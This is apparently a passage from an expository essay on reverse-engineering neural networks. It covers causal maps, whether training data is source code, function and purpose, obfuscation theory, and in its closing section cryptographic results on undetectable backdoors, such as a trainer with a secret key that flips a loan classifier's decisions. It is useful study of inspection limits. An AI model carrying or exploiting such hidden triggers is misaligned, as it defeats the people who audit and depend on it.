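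A second option is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers debated the same trade-off for probes, small models trained to read information from activations, and never agreed on how to make it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to make it for maps either.

Testing the map on new cases looks more promising. The flexible map did badly on names that weren't in its training data, which suggests that it had memorised names instead of finding a variable the model used. The proof doesn't rule out this kind of test, because it shows only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. But a map that works for new names might still fail in other untested situations.

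Software analysts don't have this problem. Even when a program has no higher-level source, the processor manual fixes the map before they open the binary. Networks have no manual specifying which combinations of activations count as variables, and this is a more serious obstacle than the lack of a source.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva propose asking only whether two networks share an interpretation, whatever it is. They accept that one interpretation can fit many networks and one network many interpretations, so they compare whole families. Two interpretations count as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

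Nobody can list all those networks, so the method samples them by altering components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. It then takes two variants of the first network and one of the second, and checks whether the two from the first are more alike than a pair from different networks. Two networks are alike if a linear formula can accurately translate the activations of each into those of the other. The method repeats this comparison many times, including with the two networks' roles swapped. The score is 0 if variants of the same network are always more alike, and 1 if they are more alike only half the time, because then the activations don't distinguish the networks.

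This measure could separate sorting programs from counting programs in networks with known algorithms. Sun and Toneva also applied it to language models doing the "Mary and John" task. Earlier researchers had found that two GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task, while the Pythia models, a family of open language models, share a different one. The average scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between them. The Pythia models ranged from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so an explanation of a small model might also apply to a much larger one that would be harder to study.

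The score measures how similar the networks' activations are, compared with the variation among versions of the same network, but it doesn't identify the algorithm. It also depends on the circuit used to decide which components are safe to alter, and Méloux and colleagues found that many circuits can pass the usual test. The comparison allows only linear translations, so two networks that do the same thing but store a variable in different nonlinear ways could get a low score.

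Sun and Toneva argue that any useful definition of equivalence must fix a level of detail and limit the allowed maps. Sutter and colleagues' result implies that if every map is allowed, every network that does the task implements every interpretation, so the comparison can't distinguish anything. Once those choices are made, two researchers can at least disagree about the same question, which has not always been the case in the debate over the Clock and the Pizza.

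## Whether training data and objective are the source code

Some people would say that a network's source code is its training data and objective (the measure that training is meant to improve). Engineers choose both, and the weights result from those choices, much as a binary results from its source. On this view, the source was never missing, and a researcher who wants it should ask the engineers for their data instead of decompiling the weights.

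### Karpathy's Software 2.0

The best-known version of this view is *Software 2.0*, a 2017 essay by Andrej Karpathy, who then led AI work at Tesla. In what he calls Software 1.0, a programmer writes explicit instructions and a compiler turns them into a binary. In Software 2.0, the programmer collects a dataset that defines the desired behaviour and picks an architecture that serves as a rough skeleton of the code. The dataset and architecture are the source code, which training compiles into a binary, the finished network.

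The essay is mainly about how programmers' work will change. Architectures and training tools were becoming standard, so Karpathy expected most programming to consist of collecting, cleaning and labelling data. When a network fails on rare cases, the team adds labelled examples of those cases instead of writing code. A Software 2.0 version of GitHub would hold datasets, and each commit would add examples or correct labels.

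This comparison describes the work well, but it is less clear about the weights, which Karpathy first calls the language that Software 2.0 is written in and later the binary. The essay also describes training as a search through possible programs for one that works. Unlike a compiler, which must preserve what a given program does, a search can return any program that passes its test.

In a June 2025 talk, Karpathy added Software 3.0, in which people program a language model by writing prompts in English. A prompt is more like ordinary source code, since people write, read and edit it. But the weights determine how the model responds to a prompt, so adding this category doesn't settle what the source code of the weights is.

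Olah compares the training objective to the goals or planning document that software engineers usually start with, before they write source code and compile it. Training turns the goal directly into weights, so interpretability has to supply something like the missing source code. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah also points out that networks do things nobody knows how to program directly, such as classifying images. People can label photographs of dogs without being able to explain how they recognise a dog, so the labels don't contain a method for recognising one.

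Karpathy and Olah both compare the weights to a binary, but they disagree about whether the training data and objective count as source code. The answer depends partly on whether training data can serve the same purposes as source code, which people use to predict what a program will do, rebuild it, change it and check it for faults.

### Predicting behaviour from the data

A one-line program for the maximum of two numbers determines the output for every possible pair. A person could infer the same rule from a table of a million pairs and their maxima, but a network trained on that table might not follow it.

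The rule behind the training data for Weiss and colleagues' email network required an @ sign in every address, but the network accepted 25.net. Someone who had read only the data would have expected the network to reject it. The behavior of Van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks depended not only on their data but also on their initial weights, and those with large initial weights failed on long strings.

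Sometimes there is no dataset to read. Karpathy also allows goals such as winning a game of Go, and mentions AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that generated its own training games by playing against itself. Its source would then be the rules of Go, the architecture and the training code. The rules fit on a page, but nobody could predict the network's moves from them.

With enough patience, a person can follow ordinary source code step by step for one input and arrive at the output, even if the program's behavior is hard to predict. Training data don't contain such steps. To find out what the network does with an input, the person would first have to train it and then run the resulting weights.

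### Rebuilding a network from its data

Programmers can check a binary by compiling the published source themselves and comparing the two files. Andrea Pappacoda (2025), a developer of the free operating system Debian, describes such reproducible builds in *Why you cannot “apt install” an LLM (yet)* as one part of delivering software safely to people who don't fully trust its author or anyone in between.

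A training run usually starts from random weights and shuffles its examples, so two runs produce different trained weights. Engineers can repeat the random choices by reusing the seed, the number from which the computer generates them. Rounding can still cause differences, because it can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chips that split a long sum among many processing units may add the parts in a different order each time. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this can slow training.

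An exact rebuild is therefore possible in principle, but the source would have to include the seed. Training is unlike compiling because changing the seed can change what a network does. A correct compiler keeps the program's specified behaviour the same, even when different settings produce different instructions.

Huang and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on the same tasks. All their networks for finding the most frequent letter decompiled to the same program, so the task and training procedure fixed the algorithm. But only some of their networks for copying lists without repeated numbers worked reliably on longer inputs, so for that task they did not fix even the behaviour on longer inputs. The random seed can make the difference between success and failure, but it is an arbitrary number that means nothing to a reader.

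The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, uses a similar contrast to argue that training data are not source code. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* notes that people can reliably rebuild the Linux kernel from its source, while even a model's creators find it hard to replicate its training. A program whose build is hard to repeat still has source code, which weakens this argument. The stronger point is that a different training run can produce a network that behaves differently.

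### Changing the data or changing the weights

A programmer can make the maximum program return the minimum by changing `>` to `<`. Someone would have to relabel every pair whose two numbers differ, then retrain, to make the same change through training data. In the small handwritten network for the maximum, flipping the signs of three weights makes the change.

That network is easy to edit because its mechanism is known. With most trained networks, nobody knows which weights to change, so it is easier to supply examples of the desired behaviour. Engineers usually do this by fine-tuning, which continues training the existing weights on new examples and doesn't require the original data.

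Neither new training data nor a direct edit is guaranteed to change only the intended behaviour. A new training example can shift every weight a little, so engineers have to test whether it has affected unrelated behaviour. Direct edits can have side effects too, and Bushnaq and colleagues' emoticon edit had more than fine-tuning did.

Debian's developers have argued about whether fine-tuning counts as modifying a program's source. In April 2025, Russ Allbery compared fine-tuning to using a library without modifying it. Hardly anyone needs to change libc, the standard C library, but Debian still supplies its source because people occasionally do.

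The following month, Sam Hartman (2025) rejected Allbery's comparison in *Proposal Alternative*. Hartman likens full fine-tuning to working in Smalltalk, a programming language in which people can modify a running system and save its entire memory as the new version. LoRA, a smaller kind of fine-tuning, stores its changes separately from the original weights, and Hartman compares it to a patch file. Hartman also doubts that people who wanted to modify a language model would start from its original training data even if they had it.

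Allbery's comparison isn't exact, because full fine-tuning changes the weights, but the point about occasional needs is a good one. Suppose a hospital discovers that a group of scans in its training set had the wrong diagnoses. Fine-tuning might correct many of the resulting mistakes. But finding out what the network would have learned without those scans would require retraining it on the rest of the original data, which the hospital couldn't do with the weights alone.

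### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

People also read source code to find out where a fault came from. The equivalent for a network would be to find the training examples responsible for a behaviour. The most direct way is to remove an example, retrain the network and see what changes.

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, which it returns as its prediction. Training minimises the average squared distance between w and the numbers 2, 4 and 9, so w ends up at their mean, 5. Without the 9, w would be 3, so including the 9 raised the prediction by 2.

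Retraining a large network for every example would cost far too much, so researchers use estimates called influence functions. The basic formula for removing one of n examples is

change in weights ≈ (1/n) × (slope of that example's error) ÷ (curvature of the average error)

The slope describes how quickly the example's error changes as the weight moves, and the curvature describes how sharply the average error bends around its lowest point. For the 9, the slope is 2 × (5 − 9) = −8 and the curvature is 2. With three examples, the estimated change is −8 / (3 × 2), or about −1.33, while the true change is −2. The estimate gets closer as the dataset grows, because each example then has less effect on the average.

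For a network with a million weights, the curvature is a table with a million rows and a million columns, so researchers have to approximate it as well. The formula also assumes that removing an example would change the weights only slightly. Retraining with another random seed could produce very different weights, so the estimate describes the run that produced this network better than it describes training on that data in general.

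The data can also help people check what a model has found. Pappacoda quotes Arian Ott's account of a model that identified a previously unknown biological marker associated with cancer. Ott says researchers could verify the association only because they had the dataset. That is a good reason to publish data, but verifying the association doesn't explain how the model detects the marker.

Allbery considers auditing one of the main purposes of source code. In a later message, Allbery argues that if a company trained a model to favour its own products, people with the data could look for the examples responsible and retrain a small model without them. People with only the weights would face a much harder reverse-engineering problem. This argument assumes that the company published the data it actually used, and the simplest way to confirm that would be to rebuild the model exactly.

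### The "preferred form" for making changes

Software licences give this question practical consequences. The GNU General Public License (GPL), one of the most widely used free-software licences, requires distributors to provide source code, which it defines, as quoted by All Things Open, as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". Distributors therefore cannot comply by providing, for example, deliberately scrambled code that nobody would want to edit.

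The Open Source Initiative applied the same idea to machine learning in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, released in October 2024. The definition requires the weights, the complete code for processing the data and training the system, and "data information", a description of the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". The description must cover where the data came from and how people selected, labelled and filtered them, and list which data others can obtain and where.

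In its FAQ, the OSI adds that developers must share data that anyone may legally copy and pass on. For data they can't share, such as patient records, a description is enough. A hospital could use that description to assemble records with the same structure from its own patients. The OSI wanted open-source AI to be possible in medicine, and feared that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a niche.

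The OSI also says that volunteers who helped develop the definition considered training code more important than data for modifying a system. It requires AI developers to publish training code but doesn't require ordinary open-source projects to publish their compilers, because compilers are standardised and training code isn't. In Karpathy's terms, the OSI requires the compiler for an AI system but accepts a description in place of part of the source.

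Volunteers found that Pythia, OLMo and T5 met the definition, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. Anyone could download the weights of Llama 2 or Mixtral, so the definition requires more than releasing the weights.

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which publishes the GPL, holds that a machine-learning application isn't free unless all its training data are, according to a statement quoted by FOSS Force. But in slides for a 2025 talk at FOSDEM, a conference for free-software developers, the FSF also says that the parts of machine learning that aren't software have no equivalent of source code. The two positions are compatible because the FSF requires the data so that users can study a model and retrain it from scratch. People can therefore demand training data without accepting Karpathy's comparison.

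In a 2026 proposal, the French consultancy inno3 treats weights in free software as equivalent to object code (compiled machine code), partly on the grounds that nobody can modify them without the information used to produce them. This claim is too strong, since people fine-tune models without the original data, and Bushnaq and colleagues edited one directly. A better argument would be that weights allow some changes but not others.

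### Debian's withdrawn proposal

Debian requires everything in "main", the section of its archive that makes up the official system, to be free software with source code. In April 2025, developers began discussing a proposal by Mo Zhou, which eight others supported. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) would have kept out of main any AI model released without its original training data or training program, even under a free licence.

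The problem is older than language models. Debian has distributed gnubg, a backgammon program, since 2001. Its weights have no source under the proposed definition, and Pappacoda says nobody cared about this for more than 20 years. Allbery, who once maintained the package, admitted to not having thought much about it.

Hartman's alternative would have accepted weights if the model's own developers modified them by further training and users could do the same, but not if the developers withheld a form they preferred. Hartman later gave the example of a spam filter. Training a good one requires real spam and private email, which the people who wrote them will probably never release under a free licence. Debian had rejected particular programs before, but Hartman objected that requiring free training data would exclude a whole type of software, however committed its developers were to free software.

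Allbery would accept that result. It might be legal to train a classifier on photographs of cats without the photographers' permission, but Debian couldn't distribute the photographs, so the classifier would have no source. Allbery was also wary of theories that data aren't source, because they are "appealingly convenient" for anyone who doesn't want to store that much data. Storing it would be difficult, since GPT-2's original dataset was 40 GB and Debian's largest package is 1 GB. Allbery would rather admit that Debian can't meet its usual standard than redefine source to avoid the problem.

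A third proposal, by Aigars Mahinovs (2025) in *Draft*, treats information about the data as the real source and the data as an intermediate product of the build. But a compiler can generate intermediate files from source automatically, while someone who has only information about the data has to collect new data. Different people would collect different data and therefore train different networks.

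Mahinovs also asked about program settings that a person had arranged by hand and saved as an unreadable binary file. Allbery agreed that this file has no separate source, because a person created it directly. By that reasoning, if someone sets a network's weights by hand, the weights are the source. If someone writes a program to set them, as Olah did for the curve detectors, that program is the source in the ordinary sense, which leaves only trained weights open to dispute.

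Zhou withdrew the proposal on 8 May 2025, explaining in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that developers weren't ready to vote, that people with other views hadn't had enough time to prepare, and that nobody knew which existing packages the rule would affect. Zhou also planned to use only a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer) to hide a backdoor in a toy network, and to ask people who preferred to modify weights how they would remove it by editing the matrices.

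Allbery agreed with the withdrawal and replied that developers, Allbery included, had not thought the question through as well as they had believed. Hartman also withdrew the alternative, which hadn't attracted enough supporters to reach the ballot.

The subject came up again in February 2026, when Thorsten Glaser resubmitted a counter-proposal from the previous year. Debian voted on AI that August, but not on whether a model in main needs its training data. In Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), the winning option, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", beat "None of the above" by 281 votes to 126. It lets contributors use AI tools as long as they take responsibility for the results.

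### How a network arose and how it works

Allbery wants source code both to show how people built a program and to let others inspect what it does. Ordinary source code can do both because programmers build a program by writing out its steps. For a trained network, the data and objective record how engineers produced it, but its steps are only in the weights.

The training data and the trained model can't substitute for each other. Zhong and colleagues' Clock and Pizza networks learned the same addition table, so a researcher can't tell from the table which method a network uses. The one-weight model would end up at 5 whether its data were 2, 4 and 9 or 5, 5 and 5, so a researcher who completely understood the trained model still wouldn't know its data.

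If a model favours one company's products, its training data might contain thousands of planted reviews. Finding them would explain where the bias came from and show engineers what to leave out of the next training run. It wouldn't show whether the network responds to the company's name or to something else the reviews have in common, or whether later fine-tuning removed the bias or only suppressed it in ordinary conversation. Answering those questions means studying the weights and activations. But even an accurate program recovered from the weights wouldn't identify who planted the reviews.

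## Recovering purpose when nobody designed the mechanism

Software reverse engineers seldom have a record of how programmers built a binary, but they can assume somebody built it for a reason. They expect each function to do a job and each compiler to follow its conventions. When something looks odd, they ask why a programmer would have wanted it.

Thinking about what a network's makers intended can mislead a reverse engineer. Alex, who solved the Jane Street puzzle, noticed that the network computed MD5 wrongly for long inputs and wondered whether the flaw was a way to reverse the hash. Alex spent two days tracing it, then wrote to Jane Street and learned that it was unintentional. But thinking about the makers' intentions had also given Alex the idea of looking for a hash function.

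The engineers who train a network want certain outputs but have no purpose in mind for any particular neuron, so a reader can't explain a neuron by guessing why someone put it there.

### Dennett on what artifacts are for

In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1990) argues that even when an object has a maker, the maker's intentions don't settle what it is for. The inventor is "just another user", who may know more than others but can be wrong. For example, people use old flat irons as doorstops, and an obsolete mainframe computer makes a good anchor for a large boat.

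When nobody can ask the maker, investigators can infer an object's purpose from what it would be good at. Scholars concluded that the Antikythera mechanism, a set of ancient Greek bronze gears found in a shipwreck, modelled the motions of the planets, because the rotation periods of its wheels fit what Greek astronomers knew. Similar reasoning can rule out a purpose. One historian thought that a device called a cerce had supported cathedral vaults during construction. Another concluded that it was only an adjustable template, because it would have been too weak when extended and would have left irregularities that the vaults don't have.

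Dennett applies the same method to living things. A biologist who asks why a bird lays four eggs can calculate what it would lose by laying three or five. Nobody chose the number, but if birds that laid four left more descendants, natural selection provides a reason for it. Many philosophers use a part's history of selection to distinguish its function from its other effects. On this view, the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make throbbing sounds, because pumping explains why animals have hearts (*Function and Teleology*).

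Dennett (1994), in *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering*, describes a company that takes apart a General Electric product and asks why the wires are so heavy or why there are extra memory registers. Its engineers assume every feature has a reason. Dennett admits that designers sometimes leave pointless features in, but thinks analysts couldn't begin without this assumption.

The essay also explains why evolved systems are harder to analyse than engineered ones. Human engineers can't foresee every side effect, so they insulate subsystems from one another and try to give each a single function. Evolution has no foresight and sometimes preserves helpful side effects, which can leave one part with several functions. An analyst who starts by dividing the system into separate jobs may never consider the right design.

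### The charge of finding purpose everywhere

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin objected that anyone can invent a plausible purpose for any trait. They compared some traits to spandrels, the roughly triangular spaces left between arches that support a dome. Spandrels are a by-product of putting a dome on arches, but mosaics can fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned them for that purpose.

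Dennett replies that such stories lead to predictions, and that a failed prediction is useful because it prompts the biologist to look for a factor the story left out. This is good advice for choosing experiments, but it doesn't fully answer the charge, because a biologist who always adds another factor will never conclude that a trait has no purpose.

Inferring an object's purpose from what it does well can also give the wrong answer. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) discusses Babylonian vessels containing iron and copper, which would work as batteries. Another theory is that they held sacred scrolls, and that their makers believed the metals protected against divine terror. The vessels' performance can't support that theory without evidence of what the makers believed.

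Other critics, including the philosopher Jerry Fodor, hold that design requires a designer, so talk of design in nature tacitly assumes an imaginary one. Vermaas and colleagues answer that only some descriptions of function refer to a designer's intentions. An engineer describing the function of an ordinary doorbell means what its designer intended, but one investigating a gas explosion may say that a light switch functioned as a detonator without supposing that anyone designed it to. Someone who says that a neuron "detects curves" can likewise mean only that this is a useful description.

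### Thompson's evolved circuit

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, shows the problem an analyst faces when a circuit's purpose is known exactly but none of its parts has an assigned job. Thompson set out to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one, using a chip whose cells and connections can be reconfigured by software. The circuit had 100 cells and no clock. Each cell reacted in a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasted a thousandth of a second.

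A string of 1,800 bits described each configuration. Thompson started with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the real chip and played it five bursts of each tone. The score depended on how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. A program made the other 49 by combining higher-scoring strings and flipping a few bits at random. After about 4,100 generations the output was a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other.

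To find the parts that mattered, Thompson then traced every connection that could lead to the output and eliminated about half the cells. Next, Thompson fixed cells at constant values, keeping each change only if the circuit still worked. This left 32 cells, some of which had no connecting path to the output. Fixing one of these severely damaged performance, even though its own result was not sent anywhere. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

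The chip's designers intended each cell to act as a logic gate, which outputs 0 or 1. Cells behave this way only if engineers follow certain rules, such as giving signals time to settle, and Thompson's procedure didn't enforce them. The evolved circuit therefore depended on physical details that the wiring diagram omits. It made errors when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C. Moving the circuit to another corner of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%, though 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

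Later analysts found that the circuit made its decision within 200 nanoseconds of the end of each input pulse, and they could explain how two of its three main sections turned a brief oscillation into a steady output. The cells without a path lay on or beside connections where timing was critical. But the analysts never found out how the circuit kept track of a pulse's length while every part they could measure was inactive. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the effect. They could still tell that the circuit was unlikely to drift into failure over time, because each pulse reset its logic.

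A network's weights are easier to study in one respect, because the network's behaviour depends only on arithmetic that the architecture specifies. A neuron can therefore affect the output only through a path of connections. But in an ordinary dense network almost every neuron has such a path, so tracing connections rules out almost no neurons.

### Components that training left behind

Gradient descent adjusts a single network instead of breeding a population, but one can still say that a component has a function by selection if training built or kept it because one of its effects lowered the error. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) calls training "Darwinian selection." In its theory, a circuit should survive to the final model only if, among other things, training keeps reinforcing it enough to offset weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights.

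Researchers can test claims about a part's purpose more directly than biologists can, because they can save copies of a network during training and retrain it with changes. They need such tests because the training objective applies to the whole network, and an individual part may have no purpose of its own.

Van Rossem and Saxe's parity network began by memorising, and its duplicate states are left over from that stage. They have no current purpose for an analyst to find.

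Unneeded layers, like spandrels, may exist only because of the size an engineer chose for the whole network. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) describes classifiers whose final layers become redundant, and a method that replaces these layers with a small substitute partway through training. Whether a network has such layers depends strongly on its capacity and the difficulty of the task.

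### Backups that may be by-products

Some components appear to be backups. In the "Mary and John" task, three attention heads in GPT-2 small do most of the copying of the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model normally scores the right name 2.57 points above the wrong one, and that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Eight other heads provide most of the compensation.

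A researcher who removes one head at a time could easily miss these eight backup heads, because they have little effect while the main three are working. Gong and colleagues therefore measured the effect of removing each head with the main three present and again without them, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking placed a random backup head above a random other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the ranking did no better than chance, so the eight compensate for the main three in particular.

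It doesn't follow that the eight are there as spares. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair is a by-product of components that always push against an earlier signal. They describe a later component's contribution to the right answer as

contribution = a fixed amount + slope × strength of the earlier signal

Suppose the fixed amount is 2 and the slope is −2. The component then contributes nothing in the intact model, where the signal's strength is 1. It looks dormant, but it is already cancelling part of the signal. A true backup would stay off until the signal became too weak:

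| Strength of earlier signal | Component that always opposes it | Backup that switches on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (removed) | 2 | 2 |

Deleting the signal gives the same result for both, so only an intermediate strength distinguishes them. Ahmad and colleagues tested intermediate strengths in four language models that judged whether statements were true. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the signal, 52 by opposing it and 16 by reinforcing it. Lines fitted to the responses at three strengths predicted those at other strengths with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the "Mary and John" task followed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the signal.

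This is good evidence that some apparent backups are always active, although the researchers chose the 81 components for their connection to words about truth, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tries to separate the two explanations in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. It attributes to a backup response 0.51 of the 0.97 points of repair seen after ten heads were removed. But apart from the removed heads and one known group of suppressing heads, it counts the net change in every component as backup, so its figure could include other opposing components like those Ahmad and colleagues describe.

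Not every circuit has a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that models use for the concept of being alive, searched again with the same method, and found no strong, compact replacement.

If no attention head ever fails during training, a head's ability to replace another can't lower the error, so selection can't explain why the head has that ability. It could be useful in networks trained with dropout, which switches off activations at random. In other networks, compensating for a missing head may be a side effect rather than a function, like the sounds a heart makes.

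### What counts as a bug

Calling something a bug implies that it should have behaved differently. Biologists make a similar judgement about traits. *The Strangeness of Functions* points out that they attribute functions to traits that cannot perform them. In a debate that Vermaas and colleagues review, the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argues that whether an artifact is malfunctioning depends on what its designers or users intended.

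The flaw in the Jane Street network is a bug because MD5 has an exact definition, which requires a length of 384 bits to be stored as the four bytes 128, 1, 0 and 0. The network stored 384, 0, 0 and 0 instead. Researchers can also check some trained networks against a rule, such as that every email address needs an @ sign.

A language model's training objective measures only how much probability the model gave to the word that came next in the training text. It doesn't sort predictions into right and wrong, because most sentences can continue in more than one way. A user may call a false or rude answer a bug, even if the model was closely imitating its training text.

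One possible test of whether a component is faulty is whether removing it lowers the error. In the modular-addition network, removing everything except the five circles from the output scores lowered the error, so the rest was faulty by this test. But the result depends on the inputs. Some of Ahmad and colleagues' components push the model away from the correct answer when it judges whether statements are true or false, but the same components might help on other text by keeping the model from being too confident.

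Function by selection gives a different standard, under which a component works properly if it does what lowered the error during training. When the model closes a long nested list with too few brackets, the averaging head in OpenAI's bracket circuit is computing the same kind of average that helped on shorter lists, so by that standard it is working properly. A programmer using the model would still call the missing bracket a bug, and would have to decide what the head should compute instead in order to fix it.

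## What obfuscation and undetectable backdoors imply for reading weights

Programmers sometimes obfuscate software, which means deliberately making it hard to read. Training can make networks hard to read without anyone intending it. Cryptographers have proved theorems about how well obfuscation can work, and these suggest a pessimistic argument about interpretability. The argument is that some programs cannot be understood from their code, and networks can contain such programs. If ordinary training produces them, studying the weights may be hopeless however good the tools become.

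### Obfuscation that analysts can undo

Most software obfuscation is weaker than that. An obfuscator might replace `x + y` with `(x ^ y) + 2*(x & y)`, where `^` marks the bits in which two numbers differ and `&` keeps the 1s they share. For 5 and 3, this gives 6 + 2 × 1 = 8. A more elaborate method translates the program into an invented instruction set and packages it with an interpreter for those instructions.

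Nappa (2026) points out in *Endogenous Interpretation* that obfuscation can permanently destroy names, types and signs of the programmer's intent, but cannot remove anything the program needs to reproduce its behaviour. Analysts can therefore run the program in an emulator and simplify the recorded steps, or sample a fragment's inputs and outputs and search for a short formula that fits them. For the example above, such a search would quickly find `x + y`. However, recorded runs cover only the paths the program took, and some malware files are incomplete without a key from the environment they run in.

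Researchers have tried similar scrambling on networks, mainly to keep users' prompts private. In *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, Florencio and Barton (2025) shuffled the numbers that stand for GPT-2's tokens, trained a network of the same size on the shuffled text, and then studied how it handled the "Mary and John" task. They report that information still flowed between layers in broadly the same way, but that attention patterns changed a lot and attempts to trace the output to particular tokens gave results too noisy to use.

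The shuffle may not have caused these changes. Token numbers are arbitrary, and every row of the embedding table starts out random, so a fixed shuffle before training shouldn't affect what a network learns. The comparison was with the standard GPT-2, which OpenAI trained separately on different text. Florencio and Barton also cite an attack that recovered nearly all prompts from shuffled activations.

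Nappa's point shows that an obfuscated program still contains the information an analyst needs, but not that anyone could extract it in a reasonable time. Cryptographic obfuscation relies on extraction taking too long to be practical.

### Why no obfuscator can hide everything

In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues studied the most ambitious goal of obfuscation, a "virtual black box" obfuscator. It would turn any program into one that behaves the same, is not vastly larger or slower, and reveals nothing beyond its behaviour. Someone who could only run the program could work out anything that a reader could efficiently work out from the obfuscated code.

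They proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. A simplified version of the idea uses a program with three long, random secrets, a, b and c:

```
P(x):
    if x == a: return b
    if x is a program and x(a) == b: return c
    return 0
```

Someone who can only run P will almost certainly never learn c, because they would have to guess a, or guess b and supply a program that returns it. But someone with the code can give P a copy of itself. P returns b when given a, so the copy passes the test in the second line and P returns c. This also works with any obfuscated version of P, because it must behave the same way.

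The proof for logic circuits needs extra steps because a circuit accepts inputs of only a fixed length, which may be too short to hold the circuit's own description. The proof also assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, the result covers even circuits with a fixed number of layers whose gates, much like simple neurons, turn on when enough of their inputs are on.

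This result is only mildly encouraging for people who read weights. It shows that code can reveal more than behaviour does, but P's secret can be recovered only because of an unusual rule. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and leave open whether obfuscation could work in a weaker sense.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The weaker goal that proved most useful is indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. If two programs are the same size and give the same output for every input, and an iO obfuscator processes one of them, no efficient reader can do better than guess which one it was. For example, b + ReLU(a − b) and a + ReLU(b − a) both compute the maximum of a and b. A reader of the obfuscated version could still see that it returns the larger number, but not which formula its author wrote.

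Interpretability researchers often want to know which method a network uses to compute its answers. Suppose someone took a Clock network and a Pizza network that give the same answer to every addition, made them the same size, and obfuscated one of them. Nobody could efficiently find out which method the obfuscated network used.

The definition doesn't require the result to be hard to read. An obfuscator with unlimited time could replace every program with the shortest one that behaves the same, or the alphabetically first if several tied. Both formulas for the maximum would become the same short program, so this obfuscator would meet the definition even though it would do much of what a decompiler does.

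However, an efficient iO obfuscator hides as much as any efficient method could. Suppose another method turned a program P into a program Q that hid more. If P is padded to the size of Q and both are obfuscated with iO, no efficient reader can tell the results apart. The obfuscated P therefore reveals no more than Q does.

For years, nobody knew whether efficient iO was possible. Every proposed method depended on a new mathematical assumption made for the purpose, and researchers disproved several of these. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, a preprint they presented at a conference in 2021, gave the first construction that relies only on well-studied problems. It assumes that no efficient attacker can do any of the following:

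- Tell random numbers from the results of linear equations in secret numbers, when every result has a small error (learning with errors).
- Do the same when most results are exact but a small share are completely wrong (learning parity with noise).
- Tell a truly random string from one that a simple generator has stretched from a shorter random string, when each output bit depends on only a few input bits.
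- Given gˣ and gʸ, tell gˣʸ from a random element, in either of two mathematical groups linked by an operation called a pairing.

Each problem must be hard even for attackers whose running time grows somewhat faster than any polynomial. No one has proved that they are this hard, but cryptographers had already studied all four for other purposes.

The construction is efficient only in the sense that the computation it needs grows polynomially, and that can still be an enormous amount. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) shows that iO can be applied to a neural network by converting the network into a logic circuit, obfuscating the circuit, and converting the result back into a network. A simple circuit for multiplying two 16-bit numbers needs more than a thousand gates, so a network with a billion weights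 could need over a trillion gates before obfuscation begins. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes such constructions as "far from practical".

### Backdoors that inspection cannot reveal

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone with secret knowledge can trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can alter any application slightly so that the classifier reverses its decision.

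They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient inspector can distinguish backdoored classifiers from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. In the black-box version, the inspector can only submit inputs and see the outputs. In the white-box version, the inspector also has the weights. Later researchers extended the white-box results:

| Theorem | What the inspector has | Networks covered | Assumption behind undetectability |
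|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) | Queries only | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) | Weights and training data | Random Fourier features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) | Weights | One hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | Finding a planted pattern in noisy data is hard |
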